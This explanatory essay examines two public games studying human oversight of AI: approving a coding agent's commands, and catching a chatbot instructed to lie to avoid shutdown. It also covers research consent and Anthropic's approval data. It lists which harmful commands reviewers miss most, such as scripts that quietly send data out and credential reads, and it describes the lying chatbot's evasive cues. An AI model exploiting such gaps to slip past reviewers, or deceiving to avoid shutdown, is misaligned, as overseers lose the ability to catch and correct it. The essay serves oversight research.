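# Consent and validity in public games that study human oversight of AI

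## What oversight games are and what two of them found

An oversight game is a public game in which players judge an AI system's actions or statements and the game's maker records their choices. In one kind, the player approves or denies commands from a program that writes software. In another, the player questions two chatbots and decides which is lying. Users and supervisors of AI systems also do both jobs outside games, and the makers publish the recorded choices as evidence about how well people do them.

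Two games from 2026 have produced such evidence. Alex Wauters launched "Continue? Y/N" in May and introduced it in *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, a post on Wauters's own blog, scalex.dev. The game gives players 60 seconds to approve or deny an AI agent's commands, and they let through about a third of the harmful ones. *RogueAI*, by Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), describes a detective game of the same name that came out of the University of Trieste in June. One of its two chatbots may lie, and the player has to shut off the liar. Players found the liar 56.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

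It is less clear what the figures measure, because a player with one minute and nothing to lose may not be in the same position as a developer at work. It is also unclear whether someone who clicks on a link to a game has agreed to take part in research.

### The permission prompt

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools that let it carry out a task in steps instead of only writing a reply. A coding agent edits files, installs software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) describe the ordinary case in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Partway through a task, the agent stops and asks permission to run a command or change the code, and the developer says yes or no. The on-screen request is the permission prompt, and the developer's answer is an approval decision.

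"Continue? Y/N" imitates the prompts of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, Claude Code pauses for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a single job, such as reorganising a program's login code, can set off dozens of prompts. They examined 21 agent systems in production use and found similar approval prompts in 15.

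A prompt usually shows the command but not its effects, which the user has to work out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step. Approving it permits whatever code is in `setup.py`. Human review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports behind that paper. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent run everything without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information (a few reports involved both).

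### Why people want data on the answers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. Anthropic reads the contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That may well be right, but the approval rate alone cannot establish it, because most of the requests are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Judging how good the answers are requires knowing which requests were harmful.

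Surveys do not fill this gap. Of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. These answers describe habits as developers remember them and include no particular decision that anyone could mark right or wrong. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They write that researchers know little about how practitioners interpret and answer individual requests, and they warn toolmakers that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

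If people catch most harmful commands, the prompt is worth the interruption. If they miss most of them, an automatic check could be safer, even though it also makes mistakes. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would become the default on most of its Claude Code plans. Its reasons included a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command planted by the researchers. In a game, the designer likewise writes the commands and decides beforehand which ones are harmful, and can therefore mark every answer.

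Games are also very cheap per answer. In the user study in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 unpaid volunteers made 12 approval decisions each, 960 in all. Wu and colleagues spent five weeks recruiting, offered US$6 for a valid response, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, 251 of them because the respondent had finished implausibly fast. "Continue? Y/N" collected 409,000 decisions, more than 400 times as many as the volunteers made. A run takes a minute in a web browser and ends with a score that players like to show to others. Some pasted their scores into the game's launch thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers (Wirbelwind, *Continue?*, 2026; Wirbelwind is the account name of the game's author).

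A press mention can do the same for a university project. A Guardian feature brought many new players to "Bot or Not?", a set of public tests in which people judge whether a hotel review, a voice recording or a singing voice is AI-made and report how confident they are and which cues they used. Lancaster University's *Original editions* (2026) counts 139,152 judgements up to 20 July 2026. Average scores ranged from 54.6% correct for singing to 69.8% for speech, but the team warns that these scores describe people who chose to take a quiz and don't estimate how the general population would do.

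### The basic terms

In this field, a threat is an action that the designer has labelled harmful, so the right answer is to deny it. The miss rate is the share of threats that people approve, so a player who approves one of four threats has a miss rate of 25%. Over-blocking is the opposite mistake, denying an action that the designer has labelled safe. For example, players of "Continue? Y/N" denied `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes the files left over from an earlier build of a program, 45% of the time. A miss rate means little without the over-blocking rate, since anyone can get a miss rate of zero by denying everything.

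The base rate is the share of all requests that are threats. In "Continue? Y/N" it was about 34%. One player in the Wirbelwind thread thought 99% of the commands in a realistic game would be innocuous, for a base rate of about 1%.

Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is named after. "Continue? Y/N" counts `cat ~/.zshrc` as a threat because the command displays a settings file in which many developers keep secret keys. If a player keeps no secrets there and approves the command for that reason, the game still records a missed threat. To that extent, the miss rate measures disagreement with the designer rather than carelessness. External validity is whether a result holds for other people, settings and stakes. RogueAI's players were visitors to an Italian science festival, and bank employees who suspect that a customer-service bot is misleading them might do better or worse.

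Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in a study after learning what it does and what happens to the data. The survey by Wu and colleagues is a conventional example. Their university's ethics board approved it, respondents had to consent before taking part, and they could withdraw their answers at the end. Wauters's two posts about "Continue? Y/N" describe no comparable step.

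### "Continue? Y/N"

The player plays the developer. The screen shows a log of what the agent has been doing, then a prompt with the next command, which the player approves or denies. Some commands are routine, such as `git status`, which lists the files that have changed. Others would wipe the player's home directory or send passwords to a stranger's server. The player loses points for approving a threat or blocking a safe command, and each error also freezes the game for a couple of seconds of a 60-second run. According to scalex.dev, the median score is 350, and a score above 2,800 puts a player in the top 5%.

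Wauters published the results in August 2026 in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. They cover more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, or about ten decisions a run. With threats making up roughly 34% of the commands, a typical run contained three or four of them. (Wauters added the statistics some time after the launch, so the first wave of players may be missing.)

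The headline figure is a mean accuracy of 66.3%. "Accuracy" is a slightly misleading name for this figure, which is the average share of threats that players caught. It doesn't count the safe commands they refused, so a player who denied everything would score 100%. Players missed 33.7% of threats on average, which is the "1 in 3" of the title.

That average combines players who behaved quite differently. About 7% approved every prompt, and the average miss rate among the rest was about 29%. While 35.2% caught every threat, only 20.8% of all players did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. The other 14.4% blocked more than that, and some blocked everything, for which the game awards the title "Human Bottleneck". Nearly a third of all sessions (32.9%) ended with a score below zero. Even the 20.8% figure needs some care, because each run included only three or four threats.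 A player with a two-in-three chance of spotting each threat would catch all of them in about a quarter of runs.

Players did much better on some kinds of threat than on others.

| Kind of threat | Example | What the example does | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | `rm -rf /` | Deletes everything on the machine | 11.7% |
| Persistent mutation | An added crontab entry | Makes a command run again on a schedule | 23.8% |
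| Exfiltration or code execution | `curl` to an unknown address | Can send data to an outside server | 33.4% |
| Scope violation | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | Displays the keys to a cloud account | 35.0% |

Players thus missed attempts to read credentials three times as often as attempts to wreck the machine. This is plausible, because programmers trade stories about `rm -rf /`, whereas people use `cat` all day to look at files, and it is dangerous only when the file is sensitive.

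Players missed `npm run analyze` more often than any other command. In JavaScript projects, `npm run` followed by a name runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under that name. The script can be anything, and an agent that can edit the file could have changed it a minute earlier. The log above the prompt displayed the script, including the part that sends data to an outside server, but 64.7% of players still approved the command. Players missed two similar commands less often, `npm run setup` (48.0%) and `npm run deploy` (44.9%). Over 9,482 decisions on the three commands, players missed the attack 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other exfiltration attacks. Wauters concludes that players may not have read the log closely, at least in a game, and no other obvious explanation covers most of the cases.

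A category's miss rate depends on which threats the designer put into it. Three of the game's 37 threats raised the exfiltration miss rate from 28.4% to 33.4%, and a designer who had included six such commands, or none, would have reported a different rate. With hundreds of thousands of decisions, chance explains very little of the gap between 11.7% and 35.0%, but the choice of examples could explain some of it.

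Over-blocking was also common. Players refused `npm config set registry https://npm.internal`, which points the package installer at a company's internal server, 59% of the time, and 43% of the time they refused a command that stops whatever program is using a particular network port. Not everyone accepts that these refusals were mistakes. Players on Hacker News disputed several of the labels, and they also found a loophole in the scoring, which Wauters soon closed.

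Wauters also looked for fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to each prompt as the prompts pile up. After excluding players who blocked everything, Wauters grouped the runs by the number of commands completed and tracked the miss rate through each run. In every group, the miss rate fell over the first couple of commands and rose again towards the end. A later addition to the launch post says that fatigue measurably set in within the 60 seconds. The results post is rightly more cautious, noting that people may have rushed the last few commands to score extra points before time ran out. The data can't distinguish fatigue from rushing, since the end of a run is also the end of the minute.

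Wauters writes on scalex.dev that the exercise is a game, not an academic study, and that the base rate is the big caveat, because threats are rare in daily work. The time pressure was also artificial, although Wauters argues that pressure to ship software quickly produces similarly hurried approvals. Wauters still thinks the numbers are useful for comparing threats with one another. This narrower claim is reasonable, because the clock, the points and the unusually high number of threats applied to both `rm -rf /` and `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, so the order of the two probably holds outside the game even if neither percentage does.

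### RogueAI

Candussio and colleagues present their game, RogueAI, as a descendant of the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In that test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In RogueAI, the player knows that both parties are machines and tries to decide which one to trust.

A session begins with a short case file that tells one of three stories. In one, somebody has sent an insulting message from a science festival's email account, and the suspects are the two chatbots that run the festival's communications. In another, a university's bank passwords have leaked, and the suspects are chatbots there. The third involves a superhero and a villain in disguise. The server then assigns the roles at random. One chatbot is instructed always to tell the truth, and the other may lie if that helps it avoid being shut off. Because the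 second chatbot can also tell the truth, the puzzle is harder than the old riddle of the two guards, in which one guard always lies and a single well-chosen question solves it.

The player can ask each chatbot up to four questions, in any order. Neither chatbot sees the other's conversation. The game has no clock or running score, and a player who runs out of ideas can request a suggested question. At the end, the player shuts off one chatbot, immediately learns which one was the liar, and can reread the transcript.

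The Trieste group ran the game for three days at a science festival, in Italian, on a shared computer, with no training beyond the rules. Visitors started 467 sessions and finished 415. Most of the 52 who quit had asked one question or none, so they probably left before getting interested. Those who finished asked 5.5 questions on average, and only 39% asked all eight.

Players picked the deceptive chatbot in 235 of the 415 sessions, or 56.6%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the sessions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 52% to 61%, so players had a slight ability to detect the liar. They did worst on the superhero story, at 46.7%, and best on the email story, at 59.9%, but with so few sessions per story the difference could be chance (p = 0.14). Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time, no better than players overall.

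RogueAI's 56.6% is in one respect easier to interpret than the 66.3% from "Continue? Y/N", because a RogueAI player can't score well by refusing everything. The player must shut off exactly one chatbot, so every wrong verdict leaves the lying chatbot on and shuts off the honest one.

Players put much the same questions to both chatbots in 64.8% of sessions, but this made no significant difference to the outcome. In 37.1% of sessions they accused a chatbot outright, and they were correct in 50.6% of those sessions, compared with 60.2% of the rest. Candussio and colleagues suggest that players who make an accusation have already made up their minds, and that accusing a chatbot gives it a chance to deny the accusation convincingly. But a gap of under ten points between groups of this size is close to what chance could produce, so it may not need an explanation. Players who pressed on the facts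 of the case, such as times and access records, did no better than those who did not.

The researchers then examined how the chatbots talked rather than what they claimed. The deceptive one gave slightly shorter answers (70.7 words on average against 75.1), used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 29.8% of its answers against 16.6%, and responded to the player with questions three times as often. The researchers used these markers and the use of trailing dots to build a classifier with logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. They trained it on four fifths of the sessions, tested it on the rest, and repeated the process until every session had been used once for testing. The classifier identified the deceptive chatbot in 75.6% of sessions. Even just picking the chatbot that used fewer words was right 60.8% of the time.

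Candussio and colleagues treat the 19-point gap between the players and the classifier as their central finding, which they take to show that people did not use signs that were there. But the comparison is slightly unfair to the players. The classifier learned from more than 300 sessions labeled with the right answer, while a first-time player saw no answers until after the verdict. A fairer comparison would be with someone who had already read a few dozen transcripts with the roles revealed.

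The signs themselves may also come partly from the script. In all three stories, the hidden instructions told the deceptive chatbot to divert the conversation if the player asked directly about the crime, and the obvious way to do that is to answer with another question. So the 75.6% shows that these particular chatbots gave themselves away, but not that AI deception in general has a recognisable style.

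Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025, and Candussio and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other models, languages, stories or players. The researchers used three stories and did not record how much experience the players, who were of all ages, had with chatbots. They also leave open whether the gap comes from a limit of untrained human judgement or from this setup, in which nobody told the players to pay attention to style.

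## The main views on using public games as evidence

People disagree about how much a player's choices reveal about AI oversight outside a game, and about what the game's maker owes its players. Some researchers consider games good tools for studying behaviour. Wauters makes the smaller claim that a game can rank threats without measuring how often people miss them, and some players doubt even that. Professional bodies in psychology and internet research hold that anyone who collects data from people online has duties to them. Others reply that recording what users do is ordinary and low-risk, and that demanding formal consent for it protects nobody. Most of these arguments predate oversight games, and a person can hold more than one of them.

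### Games as research instruments

Behavioural scientists were running games long before there were coding agents to supervise. *Understanding the value of a forecast using an online game* describes a research game as one that models a real decision and lets researchers collect the players' choices as data. Economists have used such games to simulate markets and auctions, often rewarding participants according to how well they play.

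A game can also stand in for an experiment that researchers cannot run. Gundry and Deterding (2018) mention economists, who cannot run true experiments on whole economies. Research on oversight has the same problem on a smaller scale, since no researcher would let an agent wipe a thousand developers' home directories to learn how many would approve the command. A game can show that command to anyone who plays.

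Public games can also reach many people. *Crowdsourcing for Cognitive Science* describes psychology experiments, repackaged as smartphone games, that drew 16,233 participants in a month, sixteen times the rate of an earlier smartphone project. The researchers credit the game format, the app's polish and attention on Twitter and blogs. Sea Hero Quest, a phone game about navigation, has had more than 4 million players, according to Salouhou and colleagues (2026).

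Defenders of games have some evidence that the data are good. The smartphone games reproduced standard laboratory results, although the researchers had far less control over the surroundings than in a laboratory. Some defenders argue that data from games can be better than laboratory data. Salouhou and colleagues write that cognitive scientists build web and phone applications to gather "ecologically valid" data, meaning data from conditions that resemble everyday life, from diverse populations. They cite two general defences of the method: *How games can make behavioural science better*, a 2023 comment in *Nature* by Long and colleagues, and *Using games to understand the mind* (2024) by Allen and colleagues.

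Candussio and colleagues defend RogueAI in similar terms. They accept that they gave up experimental control, particularly over who played, but say they gained reach and a more spontaneous setting. They also recorded what people did, which a survey could not have done. For example, only 6.7% of sessions included a question about what the other chatbot would say, which is the trick that solves the riddle of the two guards.

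The Trieste group has also built an extension, AutoRogueAI, that creates new cases. The player describes a theme to a second language model, the narrator, which writes the story and secretly decides how the deceptive chatbot will lie. A request for a mystery about Count Cagliostro, the eighteenth-century adventurer, produced a case about an alchemical manuscript stolen in Palermo. The festival results come only from the three fixed stories, but an extension like this could eventually address the complaint that three are too few, and it is hard to imagine a questionnaire doing the same.

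Players also benefit. Candussio and colleagues consider the reveal at the end of the game a good way to explain to the public that training a model to be truthful does not always work.

All this makes a strong case for using games to collect data, but the case for their validity is weaker. A laboratory result that a phone game reproduces may still not hold in a workplace, which may differ from the laboratory. In 2018, Gundry and Deterding complained of a lack of systematic studies of the method. Sea Hero Quest's success is therefore no reason to trust "Continue? Y/N", which needs its own evidence.

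### Rankings without rates

Wauters makes a narrower claim on scalex.dev, that the numbers only help to compare threats with one another. This claim requires less trust in the numbers because inaccurate measurements can still be useful for comparison, just as a kitchen scale that reads 200 grams heavy still shows which of two bags weighs more.

The comparison works only if the game distorts every kind of threat in roughly the same way, and the 60-second limit probably does not. A programmer recognises `rm -rf /` at a glance but has to read the log above the prompt to see the problem with `npm run analyze`. The limit should therefore make players miss `npm run analyze` more often, which may explain some of the gap between the two commands' miss rates, though probably not all of it.

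A toolmaker could still use a ranking to decide which commands need a more prominent warning, such as one that runs a familiar script whose contents the agent has just changed. But a ranking cannot show whether approval prompts are worth keeping, because that depends on how often people miss real threats.

Wauters still draws a broader conclusion, that human approval is not an acceptable substitute for sandboxing, which confines an agent to a space where it can do little damage. The title of the results post also leads with an absolute rate, "1 in 3". Wauters has other grounds for the conclusion, including Anthropic's study of paid testers and the prompts themselves. When players complained that some commands were impossible to judge without more context, Wauters agreed and replied that real prompts have the same flaw. This is a good argument against prompts, but it does little to defend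 the miss rate, because a player who lacks the information to answer correctly has not been careless.

Some players on Hacker News were more sceptical. The one who expected 99% of realistic commands to be innocuous added that people who know half the commands are dangerous will not get fatigued, because they know to be careful. Another complained that the game jumps between contexts and suggested grouping the prompts into realistic sequences. For example, a long run of file edits could get the user used to pressing Y before a sudden `npm publish`, which releases a package to the public.

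The objection about context applies to the ranking of commands as well as to their miss rates. If a command is easy to miss partly because of the twenty that came before it, a game that shuffles the commands may rank them incorrectly. Another objection is that refusing a safe command may not mean the player misjudged it. One player refused to let the agent stop the program on a network port, a command that the game labels safe, and explained that it was simple enough to run by hand. The game recorded this as over-blocking, although the player had recognised the command and preferred to keep control of it.

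### Play as research on people

Several scholarly associations have written ethical guidelines for internet research, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* describes. The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) has issued three sets since 2002, the latest dated 2019, and on its *Ethics* page it offers them as a starting point for researchers' own reflection. The British Psychological Society likewise says that its *Ethics guidelines for internet-mediated research* (2021) are not meant as a rulebook.

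The Society defines its subject broadly, as any research that collects data from or about people over the internet. It calls a study "reactive" if participants interact with the researcher or with the study's materials, as they do in an online survey. A web game whose maker publishes findings about its players fits that description quite well. On this view, the duties come from collecting data on people to learn about them, so they apply to a game much as they do to a questionnaire.

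The Society treats respect for people's autonomy, privacy and dignity as a separate principle from avoiding harm. This is a reason to doubt the claim that consent to a harmless game protects nobody. Consent protects a person's choice about whether to contribute, and they can reasonably want that choice even if no harm would follow. For example, someone might be happy to play a game for a minute but unwilling to supply evidence that developers are careless.

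The Society is flexible about how researchers honour the principle, and repeatedly says that safeguards should be proportional to risk. It accepts that researchers may sometimes use data without consent, where people have no expectation of privacy or where the scientific value justifies undisclosed observation. It also accepts that researchers may have to disguise a research question to avoid contaminating the data, though they should then normally debrief participants. The case for using data without consent weakens as the chance of identifying someone grows.

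In RogueAI, Candussio and colleagues counted the questions in the 52 abandoned sessions to work out when people lost interest. The Society warns that using partial data from someone who has left may violate that person's right to withdraw, but that discarding it may waste the time of someone who wanted to contribute. The count seems unlikely to have hurt anyone, particularly as the researchers stored no personally identifiable information. But even for such a small use of the data, a researcher following the guidelines would have decided beforehand whether to treat leaving as withdrawal.

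Invalid results are also an ethical matter, since the Society counts their spread as a possible harm. It notes that online researchers often cannot verify who is taking part or whether participants are watching television at the same time, and that repeat submissions can seriously undermine a study. Both oversight games count plays rather than people. RogueAI allows replays, so its 415 completed sessions may have come from fewer than 415 visitors. A maker who records nothing about the players protects their privacy but cannot count them. One remedy the Society suggests is checking for repeated IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on a network, but it warns that an IP address can lead back to a person.

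### Measurement as ordinary practice

The case against formal consent draws on a defence of A/B testing, in which a company randomly shows users one of two versions of something and compares the results. In 2014, Facebook published a study in which it had altered how much emotional content more than half a million users saw, and many people were outraged that it had not asked the users first. The bioethicist and lawyer Michelle Meyer thought the outrage was largely mistaken. *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (Meyer, 2015) explains the argument she and the psychologist Christopher Chabris made in the newspaper.

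In one thought experiment, a chief executive wants employees to save more for retirement and suspects that a new letter stating what colleagues of the same age save would encourage the low savers. Sending the new letter to everyone would not show whether it worked, because savings might have changed anyway. Sending it to a random half would show this, but announcing the comparison in advance would change how employees behaved and spoil the test. The executive could acceptably send everyone the old letter, or send everyone the new one on a hunch, so Meyer sees no reason for outrage if half the employees get each. The "A/B illusion" is the tendency to find such a test more suspect than an untested policy for everybody.

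Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, argues that responsible innovators should continuously test their products and practices, and that such tests are sometimes morally obligatory. One of Meyer's examples is Riot Games, which ran experiments on players of its game League of Legends to find out what reduces harassment. The company was unusually open about its testing, but as far as Meyer knew, it did not seek anything like informed consent to each experiment.

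This reasoning extends easily to "Continue? Y/N". Game makers routinely use records of play to fix the scoring or adjust the difficulty. If that is acceptable, publishing an average from the same records seems to add very little risk. The game takes only a minute, and the player gets a score. People would mostly click through a long consent form, and the British Psychological Society warns that participants skim or skip overly long consent pages.

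Under Meyer's own conditions, the defence fits a toolmaker that tests its own approval prompts better than it fits a public game. It covers low-risk tests of a practice on the people it affects, where asking for consent first would ruin the data and not merely be inconvenient. Meyer distinguishes a company's continuing users and employees from "transient passers-by", and excludes research on scientific questions unrelated to the company's relationship with its users. Most players of an oversight game are passers-by. Some of them use coding agents and might benefit from what the game reveals, but Wauters does not run those agents and cannot change their prompts.

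Meyer also does not want to leave everything to the experimenter. After the op-ed appeared, the legal scholar Ryan Calo objected that some companies experiment to extract more money from customers, and asked how anyone could tell acceptable tests from the others without notice. Meyer replied that the op-ed had never proposed letting researchers alone decide what counts as low risk. Elsewhere Meyer had repeatedly endorsed both debriefing and advance review by people with less invested in the study, whether the experimenter is an academic, a company or a "citizen scientist", a category that could easily include the author of a browser game.

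Meyer and colleagues later tested whether the illusion exists. Their 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers 16 studies with 5,873 participants from three populations. The studies described two untested policies or treatments, A and B, in each of nine domains. They compared people's approval of giving everyone A, or everyone B, with their approval of an experiment to find out which was better. According to the summary quoted in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, people often approved of giving everyone either option but disapproved of the experiment, even when they had no reason to prefer A to B.

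Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, soon raised a statistical objection to the finding, arguing that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition. Suppose half of the respondents give policy A five points and policy B one, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages three. If everyone rates an experiment by the policy they like less, the experiment averages one, even though nobody objects to experiments as such. They tested seven of the original nine scenarios and reported that a corrected analysis eliminated the effect in all seven. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, found that people do object to some experiments while approving of both policies. This result supports the position of Meyer, who was one of the paper's four authors.

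If the effect is real, a public outcry is weak evidence that an experiment wronged anyone. But the studies concern only random assignment to one policy or another, which is not what a player of an oversight game is most likely to object to. A player may not mind which commands appear on the screen but still dislike being counted, even anonymously, in a statistic about careless approvals.

### Which views fit together

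Researchers who are enthusiastic about games can still obtain formal consent. In *Using Games to Simulate Medication Adherence and Nonadherence*, researchers modified the number puzzle 2048 to simulate keeping up with a course of medicine. All 509 participants gave written informed consent, but they played in laboratories in Islamabad and Karachi, and the polling firm that recruited them offered transport. A link on Hacker News reaches far more people, partly because taking part requires much less of them.

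Defenders of games can also accept Wauters's limits. They can use a game to find out which threats people overlook, then run a more expensive study to measure how often people overlook them at work. Anyone who takes the British Psychological Society's warnings about misleading results seriously has a reason to welcome this more limited use of games.

Meyer and the Society disagree about consent, but both accept that researchers may sometimes withhold information to keep the data valid, and both want a debriefing afterwards. Rethinking Clinical Trials, summarising a talk by Meyer, suggests a simple way round the A/B effect by telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking whether they would help to find out. A game could open with a similar request in two sentences. RogueAI already partly debriefs players by revealing which chatbot lied, but a full debriefing would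 also cover what the researchers were studying and what data they kept.

Some of these views are incompatible. Treating the 33.7% miss rate as an estimate for working developers contradicts the view that games only rank threats. A game maker who values players' spontaneity above all else cannot also tell them everything in advance if that changes what they do.

### Questions that evidence could settle

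Much of the disagreement comes down to matters that someone could test:

- Do people miss the same kinds of threat at work as in the game? A researcher could place harmless imitations of the game's commands in a real coding tool and compare the two rankings. If hidden scripts came near the top of both, Wauters's claim would survive even if every percentage changed.
- Does context change the order? Half of the players could see shuffled commands, and the other half the same commands arranged as one continuous job. A version with very few threats would test the complaint about harmless prompts.
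- Do players resemble the people who approve agents' actions for a living? The game could ask about experience, and a company could have a whole team play, including those who would never have clicked on the link.
- Does a notice about research change how people play, or who plays at all? A maker could show the notice to a random half of visitors. With 20,000 runs in each half, a difference of about one percentage point in the miss rate would stand out from chance. Meyer has proposed testing ethics procedures against one another in much this way.
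- Do players mind? A maker could explain the study after the final score, offer to delete the run, and count how many people accept. If almost nobody did, the claim that formal consent protects nobody would look stronger, although the few who accepted would have a fair complaint about games that never made the offer.

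## How game decisions compare with approvals at work

Nobody seems to have put the commands from "Continue? Y/N" into working developers' coding tools and counted the threats they missed. The closest substitute is Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, who approved a dangerous command 86.4% of the time. Players of the game missed 33.7% of threats. These rates are so far apart that at least one must be a poor guide to what developers do at work, and possibly both are.

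### Anthropic's paid testers

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command could do no damage.

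Testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 16%, so chance does not explain the low rate. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users reject 3% of all prompts in ordinary use. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different people doing different work, but late in a long session, testers seem to have blocked dangerous commands only slightly more often than Claude Code users reject prompts of any kind.

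This is better evidence of fatigue than the rise in misses at the end of a game, because the testers did not have a 60-second clock running out. It isn't conclusive, though, because Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If only some sessions reached 50 prompts, the testers in those sessions may have approved things quickly all along.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, the automated check that it was about to make the default. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so using these testers as a second check would have helped very little.

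Anthropic, which used the study to justify replacing most prompts, had an obvious interest in the humans scoring low. Its announcement doesn't list the commands. It also doesn't report how often testers refused safe ones, so it is hard to know whether the 13.6% recognised the danger or just refused many commands.

Anthropic had been more cautious in the earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. There it reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, and said the mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The tester study doesn't refute this, because it measured what testers did, not what a careful reviewer can do. The August announcement still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production systems.

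Wauters welcomed the study in a note of 10 August on scalex.dev, citing the 86.4% as confirmation that asking users about everything tires them and fails to catch threats. People let many threats through in both the study and the game. But missing one threat in three is very different from missing six in seven, and the shared result doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

### Approval rates from real use

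Telemetry, the usage data that a program sends back to its maker, has the advantage of coming from people doing their own work. Anthropic reported in its earlier post that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, they were approving 97%, although they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. These figures don't measure how often users fail to reject something they should.

Suppose a developer sees 1,000 prompts, ten of which are threats, and denies 30. The approval rate is 97%, but the miss rate could be anywhere from zero, if the denials include all ten threats, to 100%, if they were all of safe commands. The telemetry looks the same in either case because nobody has marked which prompts were threats.

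A denial doesn't show that the user spotted a danger, either. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. So some of the 3% of prompts that users reject, and many of the rejected plans, are probably corrections to the work. Developers have more to disagree with in a plan than in a command such as `npm test`. The gap between 3% and 39% shows that users are willing to say no, but not that they would reject a threat.

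The rise from 93% to 97% is similarly hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer mistakes, or different prompts may have reached users, who have a lot of control over what the tool asks them. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules covered programs such as `python`, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

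A developer who writes such a rule makes one decision that may let thousands of later commands through. The telemetry doesn't count those commands as approvals, because no prompt appeared, so the approval rate leaves out much of what the least patient users let through. Players of "Continue? Y/N" can't write such a rule and have to answer a prompt for every command.

Anthropic has also published some evidence of real harm. It had a model grade the severity of sessions from May and June 2026 on a scale of 0 to 10. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions, which all came from accounts that had agreed to share data. Deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data a business depends on, counted as a 7. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at least that severe that the user had not explicitly requested. Among those in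 auto mode, 2.4% did.

These were real approvals with real consequences, unlike those in the game and the tester study. They still don't provide a miss rate, because Anthropic counted the harmful actions that went ahead but not the ones that users denied. The comparison between the two modes is also weakened because users chose their own mode, and people with sensitive projects may have kept manual approval because they had more to lose.

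The 52 real actions in Anthropic's earlier post come closer to a usable test. In each case, an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The share that employees denied would give a rough catch rate for people at work, but Anthropic does not report it. Even that rate would leave out dangerous actions that an employee approved and nobody noticed.

### What developers say about their habits

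In a survey, Wu and colleagues asked developers directly how often they approved each of seven types of action at work without close review. The types included reading secret files and running destructive commands.

The survey found no clear evidence that developers who review an agent's code carefully also review its commands more carefully than others do. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. That difference is well within what chance could produce. With groups this small, the survey can't rule out that careful code reviewers are noticeably more careful with commands, but it gives no sign that they are close to safe.

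Developers who knew about the risks did not report more care, either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but most of the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had been recruited. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

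A player of "Continue? Y/N" is already looking for threats, so the game mainly tests whether people can recognise a dangerous command when they look at it. The survey suggests that problems at work often arise because developers don't look at commands they would recognise as dangerous. Someone could therefore get an excellent score in the game and still approve the same command unread at work.

The answers are self-reports, and people may misremember their habits or describe them too favorably. Wu and colleagues note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, so they treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. Neither the 61% nor the 97% is a miss rate. They also hypothesize, but did not test, that developers review requests less closely as the number of requests in a session grows. Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% supports this, although the share of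 commands that people block only indirectly measures how closely they read.

Developers also have other chances to catch a problem. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, so someone who approves a command too quickly may still stop the agent a moment later. That may be soon enough if the agent has started rewriting the wrong file, but it is too late if the command has sent a password to a stranger.

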